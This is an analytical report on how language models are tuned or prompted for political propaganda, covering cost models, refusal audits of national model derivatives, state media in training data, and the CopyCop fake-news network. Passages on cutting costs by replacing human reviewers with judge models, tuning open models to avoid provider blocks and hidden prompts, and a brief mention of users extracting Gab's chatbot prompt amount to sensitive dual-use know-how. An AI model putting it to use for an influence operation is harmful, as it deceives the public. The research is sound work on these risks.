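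Tuning a hosted model costs more. At OpenAI's prices at the time, the 4-million-token run would have cost $100 on GPT-4o or $12 on GPT-4o mini, compared with $1.57 on a rented processor. The hosted service is convenient, and GPT-4o probably writes better, but OpenAI keeps the weights and can see the training data.

Rozado (2023) gives an earlier and better-known figure in *Danger in the Machine*, a brief for the Manhattan Institute, an American free-market think tank. He spent less than $300 on computing to make RightWingGPT, a version of OpenAI's Davinci model that gave conservative answers. The figure covers trial runs and testing as well as the final training, and it reflects OpenAI's prices because Davinci was a hosted model.

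Rozado tuned RightWingGPT on 354 answers to questions from political tests and 224 longer answers on political topics. He curated the answers by hand, drawing partly on conservative writers such as Thomas Sowell and Roger Scruton, and had another model reword the questions to enlarge the set. RightWingGPT consistently scored right of centre on political tests he had kept out of the training data. He also chose some people to talk to it, and all of them found its answers right-leaning. This is decent evidence that the tuning worked, though he reports no control model trained on balanced answers.

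Computing for such a project would now cost a couple of dollars per run. If the 578 answers averaged 300 tokens, training on each one 20 times would take fewer than 4 million tokens. Labour costs have not fallen in the same way. Curating the answers at ten minutes each would take 96 hours and, at $20 an hour, cost about $1,900, more than six times what Rozado spent on computing. An operator can have a model draft the answers, as Graham and colleagues did, but somebody still has to decide what the movement or government believes and check that the answers argue for it.

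### What the processor bill leaves out

Testing takes staff time, because the operator has to compare several versions of the model on many questions. Olejnik, for example, generated 11,520 replies and had a second local model judge each one ten times, for a total of 115,200 judgements. The computing was still cheap, but someone had to design the tests and interpret the scores.

Local-language editors are harder to replace. A judge model can check that a post supports the intended position, but an operator who doesn't know the country can't easily tell whether it sounds like something a pensioner from Saxony would write. Musser notes that stilted phrasing and badly translated idioms have often helped investigators recognise foreign propaganda. Language models make fewer such mistakes, though he expected them to have trouble with the habits of small communities.

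The operator must then distribute the posts. According to Olejnik, an automated operation needs several things besides a model, including a memory that keeps each invented person's biography consistent, rules for when to post, connections to the platforms and a way to hide where its traffic comes from. A network of fake news sites also needs domains and hosting.

Accounts are often the largest of these costs. According to Musser, maintaining a large stock of them frequently costs more than producing the content. As an illustration, if an account cost $1 and published 100 posts before the platform removed it, a million posts would need 10,000 accounts. They would cost $10,000, about 600 times the cost of generating the text.

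Actual spending on influence operations is far higher. Musser cites research on public contracts suggesting that governments paid private firms at least $60 million for influence operations between January 2019 and November 2020. Saving a few hundred dollars on computing would make no difference to these clients. The savings matter more to lone activists and small parties, but these actors also have the fewest accounts and the smallest audiences.

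### Musser's cost model, then and now

Musser, then at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, wanted to know when a language model makes propaganda cheaper to write. His model covers only the writing and leaves out accounts and distribution. It has five quantities:

- w, the hourly wage of a propagandist, from $1.41 to $9.53;
- L, the number of posts a person writes in an hour, from 5 to 25;
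- α, how many times faster a person can generate and review a post than write one, from 2 to 10;
- IC, the computing cost of one machine-written post, from $0.0006 to $0.024;
- p, the share of machine-written posts that are usable, perhaps after a light edit.

A post written by hand costs w / L. With a language model, the reviewer spends w / (αL) on each post and has to look at 1 / p posts to find a usable one. The model therefore saves money when

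(w / (αL) + IC) / p < w / L

If computing costs almost nothing, this reduces to α > 1 / p, the simple test that Goldstein and colleagues gave.

The wage and output figures come from reporting on Russian operations, mainly the Internet Research Agency. In 2022 Cyber Front Z, a group apparently linked to the agency, offered a job to a journalist from the St Petersburg outlet Fontanka and expected 200 comments per shift. The range for α, which accounts for most of the uncertainty about when a model breaks even, has weaker support because Musser took it from studies of programmers using AI to write code.

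He drew 10,000 random combinations from these ranges. On average, a model broke even when 25% of its posts were usable. If 75% were usable, an operator could expect to save about $3 million on ten million posts, though estimates ranged from $430,000 to $9.4 million.

Using the average of each of Musser's ranges gives nearly the same results, so the model is easy to rerun with today's computing costs. In the table, only IC changes, from the middle of Musser's range to the $16 per million posts estimated above for an H100.

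| | Musser's prices, 2023 | Prices in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing cost per post | $0.0123 | $0.000016 |
| Share of usable posts needed to break even | 25% | 20% |
| Saving on ten million posts, if 75% are usable | $3.1 million | $3.2 million |
| Reduction in writing costs | 69% | 73% |

On these figures, computing has become several hundred times cheaper, but the saving has risen by only about 5% because reviewers account for nearly all of the remaining cost. They have to check 13.3 million posts to find ten million usable ones. At an average of 8.9 cents per post checked, that costs about $1.2 million, compared with a little over $200 for computing.

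An operator can therefore save far more by dropping the reviewers than by finding a cheaper processor. Musser thought in 2023 that most operators would still want a person to check each post, unless they only wanted to distract people. Olejnik argues that full automation is now feasible because a second model can do the checking. If the second model assessed each post ten times and wrote 150 tokens per assessment, checking ten million posts would cost about $6,000 at the speed Mills measured.

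It is less clear that a judge model checks the right things. In one of Olejnik's examples, a "far-right" persona replies to a post about whether the chicken or the egg came first. The reply is mostly sarcasm, with a jibe about liberals, and the judge scores it 5 out of 5 for its far-right perspective. A judge that scores rudeness as ideology would approve many posts that a human editor would reject. No people rated the replies, so the study can't show how often this happened.

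Musser also estimated when tuning an open model becomes cheaper than using a hosted one whose provider blocks misuse. He assumed that tuning cost $600, that both models produced usable posts 85% of the time, and that the provider caught the operator once in every thousand posts. He also assumed that each block took up half an hour to two hours of a worker's time. Under these assumptions, tuning became cheaper after about 130,000 posts.

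That threshold is proportional to the cost of tuning. At $1.57, it drops to about 340 posts. If the operator also spends $2,000 on preparing and checking the data, it rises to more than 430,000. Whether tuning is worthwhile for a small campaign therefore depends far more on how one counts staff time than on the price of processors.

Musser estimated that training a new model from scratch would cost $4.6 million and would be cheaper than using a tuned open model only for campaigns of more than about 410 million posts. The Chinese government reportedly fabricates around 448 million social media comments a year, but many separate offices write them, and none would recover the full cost of training a model. Open-weight models have also improved a great deal since 2023, which further weakens the case for training from scratch if the only goal is propaganda.

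Propagandists won't necessarily use language models just because the costs are low. Musser points out that some agencies may gain status from a large staff and so have little reason to shrink it. Analysts also expected a wave of Russian deepfakes in the 2010s, long before fabricated images became common in disinformation. Musser suggests that ease of use matters more to propagandists than raw capability, and a prompt is clearly easier to use than a tuned model.

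### When a prompt is enough

Olejnik's persona experiment gives an idea of how reliable prompting is. He used three open-weight models with 24 to 30 billion parameters, as well as Gemini Nano, a smaller model built into Google's Chrome browser. Each model received eight personas, from moderate to far left and far right, and replied to 180 threads from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their views.

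The judge model scored how well each reply matched its persona's style, tone and politics from 1 to 5, and the typical score was between 4.1 and 4.3. None of the 11,520 replies was a refusal. When the far-left and far-right personas answered a post directly, the judge rated 42% to 64% of their replies as extreme, depending on the model. When they had to rebut another person's comment, the share rose to between 69% and 85%.

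An operator who wants a few sentences of partisan argument in English could use almost any of these models. But the threads came from an ordinary debating forum, so the absence of refusals doesn't show that the models would write whatever they were asked to. The experiment also tested only single replies in English.

A much larger study, *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2025), found a less clear pattern. It tested seven open-weight models, four with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three with at least 70 billion. The models answered the Political Compass Test while playing 200,000 invented people, such as a historian from Ankara or an athletics coach from Sri Lanka. When the personas had no political label, most landed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart, where the models also tend to land without a persona.

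The researchers then added the label "right-authoritarian" or "left-libertarian" to each persona. The "right-authoritarian" label moved all seven models in the intended direction on both axes. The large models moved most, by about 5 points to the right on the economic axis and 7 points towards authoritarian on the social axis. Both axes run from −10 to 10.

The "left-libertarian" label was less reliable. All three large models moved left on economics, but three of the four small ones moved right. Qwen2.5-7B shifted 2.8 points to the right, compared with 1.6 under the "right-authoritarian" label. The small models may have associated "libertarian" with free markets, as Americans often do, and given it more weight than "left". An operator who noticed the problem might be able to fix it with a clearer prompt.

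Small changes in wording also matter. When Bernardelle and colleagues rephrased the prompt, Mistral-7B's average position on the chart moved by about 1.6 points, slightly more than the 1.4 points that the "right-authoritarian" label moved it on the economic axis. These are only forced answers to a questionnaire, but they suggest that an operator should test a prompt on the model it will run on, especially if the model is small.

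For most short-lived campaigns, a prompt is probably the better choice. It has no training cost, and the operator can change it within minutes when the news changes and reuse it with a better model as soon as one comes out. A tuned model needs more training and testing for each of these changes.

### When tuning pays

Musser's formula and average figures imply that raising the share of usable posts from 75% to 90% saves about 2 cents per usable post, or $20,000 per million. If tuning costs $2,000 including staff time, the operator recovers it after about 100,000 usable posts. But if a good prompt already gives 95% usable posts and tuning raises this to 98%, the saving is less than $3,000 per million. An operator who doesn't review posts saves almost nothing, although better posts might still be worth having.

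The clearest reason to expect more usable posts from a tuned model is that its style is closer to that of human posts. Dawkins and colleagues compared human tweets with posts from ordinary GPT-4o and a tuned version, using a scale on which 0 means no difference and 1 means that every machine-written post exceeds every human one. For the number of emojis, ordinary GPT-4o scored 0.92 and the tuned version 0.05. For length, the score fell from 0.60 to 0.08. Tuned models also swore about as often as people did, though GPT-4o went from using more hashtags than people to using fewer.

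A prompt can ask for fewer emojis, but it is harder to describe everything that makes a post sound local. Examples written by real people already contain those features, and they also make the resulting posts harder to detect. Prompts can be poor at controlling even simple features such as length. Olejnik asked for about 300 characters, but in direct replies the share of posts within 20% of that length ranged from 3% to 25%, depending on the model.

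Tuning also makes sense when the operator won't control how people use the model, because the slant is in the weights and doesn't depend on a prompt. Someone who publishes a nationalist chatbot for download can't rely on each user to keep the right prompt in place, and neither can a firm that gives a model to many contractors. Tuning also avoids the risk that a prompt will leak and reveal the campaign's aims, as has happened to some operators.

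A model with 1 billion parameters needs about an eighth of the arithmetic of one with 8 billion, and Dawkins and colleagues needed only 2.2 gigabytes of graphics memory to tune theirs. They suggest that somebody could retrain such a model in ten minutes to follow breaking news. An operator who rents processors by the hour saves little money by using a smaller model, since even a larger one writes a million posts for a few dollars. The smaller size matters more to someone who wants to run the model on ordinary phones or old laptops, where a larger one wouldn't fit.

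## Public chatbots and national models tuned to a worldview

Some chatbots openly promote a political view. China requires all public chatbots to support official values, an American company has retrained a Chinese model to remove Beijing's positions, and some political movements run their own chatbots. Many more developers have adapted foreign open-weight models to a national language or culture, usually for practical reasons such as improving the model's Ukrainian or its knowledge of Taiwan. Some of these adapted models still expressed political views that their developers especially wanted to avoid.

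### China's content rule

Since August 2023, anyone offering generative AI to the public in China has had to uphold the "socialist core values", the Communist Party's official list of virtues. *Exporting Ideologies via AI?* (Ito and Takaguchi, 2025) describes the rule, which comes from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. Article 4 also forbids content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, encourages secession or damages the national image. Foreign companies that serve the Chinese public must also comply.

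A technical standard of February 2024 turned these values into pass marks. Sixty experts from 35 institutions, including Alibaba and Huawei, drafted it. Developers have to sample each source of training text and reject it if more than 5% is "illegal or harmful", and they can't use sites that China blocks, such as Wikipedia. The finished model then has to pass three tests:

- at least 90% of its answers to 1,000 or more questions on the regulated subjects must be acceptable;
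- it must refuse at least 95% of 300 or more questions that it ought to refuse;
- it may refuse no more than 5% of 300 or more questions that it ought to answer.

Without the limit on unnecessary refusals, a developer could pass by making the model refuse anything political. The limit pushes companies to build models that discuss China in approved terms. Companies also have a commercial reason to avoid unapproved answers. Shares in the Chinese company iFlytek fell by nearly 10% in October 2023 after its model described Mao Zedong as "narrow-minded".

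Hosted Chinese chatbots have further safeguards around the model. In 2023 Baidu, which runs China's largest search engine, described a system that cleans the training data and screens both users' words and the model's output. A downloaded open-weight Chinese model lacks this screening but keeps whatever the training put into its weights.

A chatbot trained on Xi Jinping Thought, the doctrine named after China's leader, is the most literal case of a model trained on an official worldview. The Financial Times reported in May 2024 that a research institute under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, had built the chatbot and was using it internally. It shows what the regulator wants from a chatbot but is poor evidence of what ordinary Chinese users read.

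### R1 1776 and the chatbots of movements

In February 2025 Perplexity, an American search company, released R1 1776, a derivative of the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-R1. The original tended to avoid subjects such as Taiwan or repeat the Chinese government's positions on them. Perplexity's experts listed about 300 topics that the government censors. The company collected some 40,000 prompts on these topics in several languages and trained the model on factual answers. It then tested the model on more than 1,000 prompts and reported that it rarely evaded them and reasoned about as well as the original.

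R1 1776 is good evidence that a company can retrain a very large model away from a state's line without obvious damage. But Perplexity ran the tests itself, and they measured whether the model evaded questions, not whether its answers were balanced. The model's name, which refers to the year of American independence, suggests a viewpoint of its own. The change was also somewhat fragile. Can Rager and colleagues found in 2025 that a smaller, 70-billion-parameter version held up well, but a compressed copy of it went back to refusing questions in line with the Chinese government.

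Political movements can give a chatbot a slant without retraining the model. Gab, an American social network popular with the far right, launched a chatbot called Arya in 2024. Users soon got it to reveal its hidden prompt, which instructed it to believe that climate change was a scam and that accounts of the Holocaust were exaggerated. So at least part of Arya's slant came from its prompt. A company can also introduce a slant this way unintentionally. Waight and colleagues note that xAI acknowledged that a change to the software behind its chatbot Grok had steered it towards one political topic.

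Two other projects, OpinionGPT and Rozado's RightWingGPT, did change the weights. Haller, Aynetdinov and Akbik described OpinionGPT in 2024. They tuned Llama on answers from Reddit forums for particular groups, such as conservatives, liberals or Germans, and let visitors compare the results. OpinionGPT was meant to make bias visible, and it labelled each answer with the group it imitated. A party could use the same technique for a campaign chatbot, with or without the labels.

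Qatar's Fanar project made one of its models by further training Google's Gemma 2 on Arabic and English text. It answers religious questions using a separate system that retrieves Islamic sources. Its developers can inspect and correct the retrieved texts more easily than they could a doctrine stored in the model's weights.

### Chinese models adapted in Japan

A developer who starts from a Chinese model may unintentionally inherit an official slant. Alibaba's Qwen is a popular base in Japan because it handles Japanese well and its licence allows commercial use. By the end of July 2025, Ito and Takaguchi had found 19 open derivatives of Qwen and DeepSeek models from six Japanese companies, with about 133,500 downloads in total. The companies typically continue a model's pretraining on Japanese text and then often fine-tune it, though they rarely publish the details.

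Ito and Takaguchi tested four of these derivatives, all based on Qwen, alongside 17 Chinese models and four versions of Meta's Llama. They asked the models 300 questions in Chinese, taken from a set that a Chinese standards institute and Fudan University had published to help companies comply with the content rule. The questions concern overthrowing the state, damaging national security or image, and threatening national unity. The researchers then counted answers containing phrases such as "I cannot answer" or "As an AI language model".

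| Models | Number tested | Average share of refusals or reservations | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 17 | 40.7% | 0% and 67% |
| Japanese derivatives of Qwen | 4 | 11.7% | 0% and 35.7% |
| Llama | 4 | 5.8% | 0% and 21.3% |

Refusal rates varied widely among the models behind each average. Two of the Japanese derivatives had a rate of zero, one had 11% and one 35.7%, so adaptation apparently removed the Chinese models' refusals in some derivatives and left many of them in others. The Llama average comes almost entirely from Llama 2 13B, which refused more often than three of the four Japanese models. Baichuan 7B, from a Beijing start-up, never refused, so Chinese origin doesn't guarantee refusals.

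Refusals are also a rough measure of ideology. One question asks how to use false information to build support for the Uyghur independence movement, which a developer anywhere might train a model to decline. The keyword count also misses answers that give Beijing's position without refusing. One derivative generated the statement that "Taiwan is an inseparable part of China", and another generated an answer describing the Uyghur independence movement as illegal and violent. These answers are better evidence of an inherited slant than the percentages, although Ito and Takaguchi give only examples, not a count.

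Testing in Chinese probably exaggerates the slant Japanese users would see. Waight and colleagues found that a slant from Chinese text was strongest in Chinese, but these models' users mostly write in Japanese. Asking the same questions in Japanese would be easy and more relevant.

Nobody knows why two of the derivatives lost the slant. All four had continued pretraining on Japanese text, so that alone can't be the reason. Some companies may have started with the plain pretrained version of Qwen, before Alibaba had tuned it for conversation, while others started with the chat version and inherited its refusals. Ito and Takaguchi don't name the four models, so this is hard to check. They point out that a Japanese government programme has registered some derivatives of Chinese models as "domestic base models", though the label doesn't show where the models' political answers come from.

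### Taiwan's chatbot with Beijing's answers

In October 2023 a researcher at Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national research academy, put a test version of a chatbot called CKIP-Llama-2-7b online. According to Radio Free Asia's *Taiwanese AI taken down after it repeats Chinese government line* (2023), the chatbot gave its nationality as Chinese, named Xi Jinping as the national leader and China's anthem as its own, and put National Day on 1 October, the anniversary of the founding of the People's Republic (Taiwan's is on 10 October). The academy removed it on 9 October, three days after its release.

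The chatbot's pro-Beijing slant was unintentional. Ting and Chung (2023) report in *Local AI taken offline after China mix-up* that Academia Sinica described the chatbot as the partial result of individual researchers' work, not an official product. The project aimed to make Llama 2 better at traditional Chinese, the script used in Taiwan, and to analyse figures and events from the Ming and Qing dynasties. The researcher in charge said the design had not anticipated questions about the anthem and National Day.

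The academy's president, James Liao, said the researcher had converted mainland data from simplified to traditional characters, which a Taipei Times editorial (2023) says was done to save time. Converting the characters does not change what the text says, so an answer that gives 1 October as National Day will still do so after conversion.

The chatbot replied that Fudan University's language laboratory and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory had developed it, which supports this explanation. A model usually learns such a self-description from example conversations, so some of the examples were probably written for or by a mainland chatbot.

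Much of the other training text was Taiwanese. Ting and Chung list Wikipedia articles in traditional Chinese, abstracts of Taiwanese theses, and a Chinese collection of instructions and answers. But few thesis abstracts give the date of National Day, and hardly any are conversations. A small number of mainland dialogues could therefore have determined the answers to basic questions about the country, even if most of the text came from Taiwan.

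Lee Yuh-jye, a research fellow at the academy, gave a somewhat different explanation to the Taipei Times (2023) in November, blaming Chinese web content that had reached the chatbot through Llama 2. This seems less likely to be the main cause, because Llama 2's original training data contained so little Chinese. But Radio Free Asia reports that the chatbot was also partly based on Atom-7B, a Chinese developer community's version of Llama 2. Without testing Atom on the same questions, nobody can say how much of the slant was already in the base model.

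The project was small, but its exact cost is uncertain. Global Times' *Taiwan ‘self-developed’ AI language model says ‘the island belongs to China’* (2023) puts it at NT$300,000, or about $9,300, and attributes the figure to unnamed Taiwanese media. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper with a political interest in the story, so the figure needs a better source. Global Voices, an international network of writers, reports only that the academy described a small team with limited funding. The model's answers are much better documented, since many users and several news organisations recorded them and the academy admitted the problem.

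Taiwan's government was already developing its own model, the Trustworthy AI Dialogue Engine (TAIDE). It is also built on Llama, but Global Voices reports that its developers limited the added text to local sources such as government documents, newspapers, research papers and university materials. The first versions, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, came out in April 2024. AI Taiwan's *Applications of Taiwan's new AI dialogue engine highlighted* reports more than 6,000 downloads of the smaller one within half a month of its release. PDIS's *Taiwan’s version of ChatGPT “TAIDE” downloaded over 170,000 times* describes later versions built on Llama 3 and 3.1.

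TAIDE is a clear case of cultural adaptation. The state runs it and chooses the texts, as in China, but doesn't hide the model's origin, and the law doesn't require other Taiwanese chatbots to agree with it. Selecting local sources should prevent the mistake over National Day. Only tests can show whether it also gives the model a consistently Taiwanese view of harder questions.

### The audit of Ukrainian and Russian derivatives

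*Friend or Foe*, a June 2026 paper, applied this kind of test to Ukraine. It compared Gemma 3 12B with three of its derivatives: Lapa and MamayLM, which are for Ukrainian users, and Saiga, which is for Russian users. MamayLM comes from INSAIT, a Bulgarian research institute. None of the three is a propaganda model, and one would expect the two models for Ukrainian users to reject Russian claims about the war most firmly.

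The researchers chose ten disputes, such as whether Ukrainians are a separate nation and whether the Euromaidan protests of 2013–14 were a coup organised by the United States. For each dispute, four models had to divide 100% between the factual position and the Russian claim. They did this in English, Ukrainian and Russian, and in two formats, giving 240 scores in total. In the analytical format, the model had to act as a neutral historian and rank the arguments before giving a number, while in the conversational format it had to write a few sentences on each side.

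The most striking results came from the analytical prompts in Russian:

| Model | Intended users | Average support for the factual position | Difference from Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | General | 70% | |
| Lapa | Ukrainian | 50.5% | −19.5 points |
| MamayLM | Ukrainian | 77.5% | +7.5 points |
| Saiga | Russian | 78% | +8 points |

Lapa gave the Russian claim the larger share in six of the ten disputes. On the claim that Ukraine has a "Nazi regime" that needs "denazification", Lapa gave the factual position 30% and Saiga gave it 95%. Both answers mentioned Ukraine's democratic record and the poor results of its far-right parties, but Saiga's labeled the Russian arguments as propaganda, while Lapa's presented them as legitimate points of equal standing.

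*Friend or Foe* calls this a "Fine-Tuning Paradox", in which the Ukrainian-oriented model, Lapa, resists Russian claims least and the Russian-oriented model resists them most. Lapa's poor result looks solid within the test, since it scored lowest in all three languages and both formats. On the analytical prompts, it scored below the four-model average by 9.5 points in English, 12 in Ukrainian and 18.5 in Russian.

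The evidence for the other half of the paradox is very weak. Saiga beat MamayLM by half a point on average, and raising a single MamayLM answer from 75% to 80% would have tied them. MamayLM, also a Ukrainian-oriented model, did better than Gemma. The two Ukrainian derivatives were 27 points apart, so a model's intended nationality explains little in either direction.

Three derivatives are also too few to establish a pattern. If national orientation didn't affect the scores, the Russian model would still come first about one time in three, and a Ukrainian model would then have to come last. Running each prompt five times adds no evidence, because the researchers had turned off the randomness and got the same score every time.

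The scores were also sometimes inconsistent. Asked in Russian whether Ukrainians are a separate nation, Gemma wrote that the evidence for this was "significantly stronger" but then gave it only 35%. In the conversational format it gave 75%. MamayLM scored 8.5 points above the four-model average on the analytical prompts in Russian but slightly below it on the conversational ones. As with questionnaires, the written answers probably matter more than the scores.

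*Friend or Foe* suggests that Lapa's training text was mostly literary, cultural and everyday Ukrainian, with little political argument, and that its Russian answers therefore rely on whatever Gemma had already learned. Saiga's text may have included more Russian writing that disputes the Kremlin's claims. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't examine either model's training text. To test it, someone would have to train copies of Gemma on Ukrainian text, some with political material and some without, and compare them.

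Four models are enough to refute the assumption that a national model always takes the national side, because one of them, Lapa, does not. But an assessor who asked only about Crimea and the massacre of civilians in Bucha would have found nothing unusual. On Crimea, all four models gave the factual position exactly 75% on the analytical prompt in Russian, and on Bucha even Lapa never went below 60%.

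### Why small languages are exposed

Developers who adapt a model to a small language usually depend on web text, and governments publish a lot of it. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched for state media sites in FineWeb, a large public collection of web pages for training models. They found 118 million articles in 114 languages. Their definition of state media includes editorially independent public broadcasters, such as the BBC, so they also recorded which outlets a government controls.

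| Language | Share of web pages from state media | Share of those from controlled outlets | Controlled outlets' share of all pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% | 10.4% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% | 6.7% |
| Hausa | 7.0% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% | 5.8% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% | 4.4% |

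The last column multiplies the two before it and is the better guide to the risk. Norwegian Nynorsk and Belarusian have almost the same share of state media, but the Nynorsk share comes from independent public broadcasters. Large languages look safer because other text dilutes the official output. State media account for 1% of Russian pages and 0.2% of Chinese ones, even though both governments publish a great deal.

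Not all "controlled" pages support the government that rules most of a language's speakers. The classification dates from 2025 and counts the US Agency for Global Media, the parent of Radio Free Asia and Radio Free Europe, as state-controlled. Both broadcasters are highly critical of the governments they cover. Beijing's share for Uyghur could therefore be a good deal smaller than the 10.4% classed as controlled.

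Counting by website, however, misses official text that other sites have copied. Waight and colleagues searched for matching wording in the Chinese part of CulturaX, another public training collection. They found that 1.64% of documents shared long passages with state-coordinated media, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned leading politicians or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site.

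Twelve per cent of 1.64% is about 0.2%, the share that Li and colleagues found for Chinese by counting websites. The match may be a coincidence, because the two teams used different collections and lists of outlets. Still, it suggests that website counts could miss most of the official wording in circulation. In Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026), Brandon Stewart, one of Waight's co-authors, uses the term "recirculation" for the way phrases move between newspapers, apps and ordinary web pages until they look like common knowledge.

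Commercial models have evidently learned some of these phrases. Waight and colleagues gave several models the first ten words of distinctive 20-word passages from Chinese state-coordinated media, and the models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the passages. Nine research assistants also compared GPT-3.5's Chinese and English answers to the same questions about China, without knowing which was which, and judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75% of the time. On questions unrelated to China, they chose the Chinese answer about half the time.

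To see whether this extends beyond China, Waight and colleagues audited 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of its language's speakers. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus about 134 prompts per country, once in the national language and once in English. A judge model picked the answer that was more favourable to the country's government or institutions. The less press freedom a country had, the more often the judge picked the national-language answer. In the countries with the freest press, it picked that answer about half the time or less.

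The pattern held when the researchers used Chinese or Spanish for comparison instead of English, and when they used other measures of press freedom. It is still a correlation across 37 countries. Unfree countries also tend to be poorer and to have less text online, and people there may write more politely about their rulers for reasons other than state media. Training Llama directly on scripted articles gave better evidence of cause, but only for China. Together, the two findings make it likely that a developer who trains a Turkmen or Belarusian model on unfiltered web text will unintentionally give it some of the government's outlook.

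This problem may be growing in English too. In the English part of FineWeb, the share of state-media pages that came from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025, according to Li and colleagues. The jump since 2024 is due more to independent broadcasters blocking web crawlers than to propaganda. All state media together make up less than 1% of English pages, so the effect on a general English model should be small, but it would be larger in a dataset built from free international news.

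### Filtering the text and choosing what to retrieve

Tilde, a Latvian language-technology company, tried to keep propaganda out of its open-weight model for 34 European languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trained the 30-billion-parameter model from scratch, which let it choose all of the training text. Tilde first removed websites that authorities in the EU had banned for spreading propaganda. The remaining Russian pages included strongly anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian material, so Tilde sorted the Russian documents into 200 groups by topic and deleted the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT issues. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

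The method is cheap, but it filters text by subject rather than viewpoint, so it would remove a Russian historian's rebuttal of the Kremlin's account of Ukraine along with the account itself. If *Friend or Foe* is right that Saiga did well because it had seen Russian arguments against official claims, deleting whole topics could leave a model less able to reject those claims. Bergmanis and colleagues tested the base model on grammar, reading comprehension and general knowledge, so their results can't show whether the filter helped or harmed its political answers.

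Someone adapting an existing model can't filter its original training text, but they can filter the text they add and fully control what the chatbot retrieves. Li and colleagues tested how much retrieved documents affect a model's answers. They asked GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Command-R and Llama 3.1 8B 720 questions about 251 disputed territories, in the languages of the claimant countries, and had each model choose the rightful owner from the claimants. The models answered with no documents, with Wikipedia articles or with state media articles. All four models were old by 2026, and newer ones may handle conflicting sources better.

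Wikipedia articles brought the models' English answers closer to Wikipedia's position in seven of eight settings. State media articles moved them further away in eight of sixteen settings and closer in two. Li and colleagues call this a loss of factuality, though on disputed borders the result shows only that the answers agreed less with Wikipedia.

The choice of outlets strongly affected bias. In one arrangement, a question in Russian retrieved only Russian state media and a question in Ukrainian only Ukrainian media. Agreement with Wikipedia then depended heavily on the language of the question. When the articles were in English and aimed at foreigners, Llama and Command-R agreed with Wikipedia more than twice as often when asked in the language of the country that controlled the territory as when asked in the other claimants' languages. Articles in the countries' own languages had a weaker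 effect. The English articles may be more partisan, or the models may be more easily swayed by English text, but the experiment can't show which.

Pooling state media from all the claimants made every model's answers more consistent across languages, but it also produced the lowest agreement with Wikipedia. A balanced set of partisan sources was therefore no substitute for a reliable one. If a national chatbot searches the web, the sites it is allowed to use could affect its answers as much as its tuning does.

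## Which covert campaigns have used open models

CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news sites, is the only covert campaign with good public evidence that it used an open-weight model. Some of its articles still contain the model's comments on its instructions, which show that at least part of the articles' slant came from prompts. Nobody has published proof that a state or a hired firm has used a model fine-tuned to a political or national viewpoint in a covert campaign.

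In the table, "likely" means several separate traces point to an open-weight model. "Alleged" means the claim depends on someone's statement or on internal documents that outsiders can't check. "Confirmed" would mean an outsider had examined the campaign's server or model files and published the results, but no campaign meets that standard.

| Campaign | Open-weight model? | Source of the slant |
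|---|---|---|
| CopyCop, Russian fake news sites | Likely | Instructions, at least in part; tuning unproven |
| Chinese police "cyber special operations" | Alleged | Unknown |
| GoLaxy, a Chinese company | Alleged | Unknown |
| Rybar, a Russian media network | None known; used ChatGPT | Prompts |
| International Burke Institute, a think tank promoted from Russia | None known; used ChatGPT | Prompts |
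| LKM Company, a French advertising agency | None known; used Claude | Instructions |
| Fake Bengali news for Awami League supporters | None known; used Claude | Instructions |

"None known" is weak evidence that a campaign used no open models, because OpenAI and Anthropic see only the use of their own models, and an operator may use several models.

### CopyCop's sites and sponsors

CopyCop set up more than 300 websites between January and September 2025, according to Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025). At least 141 posed as French news outlets, 94 targeted Germany's federal election and 35 posed as American local news. Others belonged to an invented fact-checking organisation called Truefact, with pages in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili, languages the network had never used before. Some of these looked unfinished, with the Turkish and Ukrainian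 pages still called "The World Times", the website template's default name.

The sites mostly republish real news rewritten by a language model, which makes them look like working newsrooms. Occasionally the operators use a site to launch a fabricated story, which pro-Russian influencers then spread. Only six of the 35 American sites had carried such a story or been mentioned on social media. One story used a forged letter, supposedly from the office of Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky, to claim that he was paying journalists to attack Donald Trump.

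Recorded Future thinks people probably prepare these fabrications, so the model mainly supplies the filler around them. The model also rewrites some of them. A fake exclusive about Russian plans to attack Ukrainian cities ended with a note explaining what "this rewrite" was meant to achieve.

John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely operates the sites. Recorded Future bases this partly on a server in Russia that hosts both his personal projects and CopyCop sites. He apparently has support from the Moscow-based Center for Geopolitical Expertise (CGE) and from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The US Treasury sanctioned the CGE in December 2024 for trying to interfere in that year's presidential election. The Treasury and the Washington Post have both reported that the GRU paid for the servers running Dougan's language models.

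Generating the text would have taken very little of that money. If the 2,646 French articles that researchers later collected averaged 500 tokens, one rented processor could generate them all in about 12 minutes at the speed Mills measured for Kolibri. The funding is therefore better evidence of who is behind the network than of how advanced its model is.

### The evidence for Llama 3

In March 2025, a site linked to Dougan displayed a login page for Open WebUI, a program people often use to chat with models on their own servers. In an interview with French media, Dougan showed a script that called Ollama, which runs models locally, and said he didn't rely on commercial AI services. Together with the Treasury's account, this evidence makes it very likely that CopyCop runs its own model, but it doesn't show which one, because both programs work with many models.

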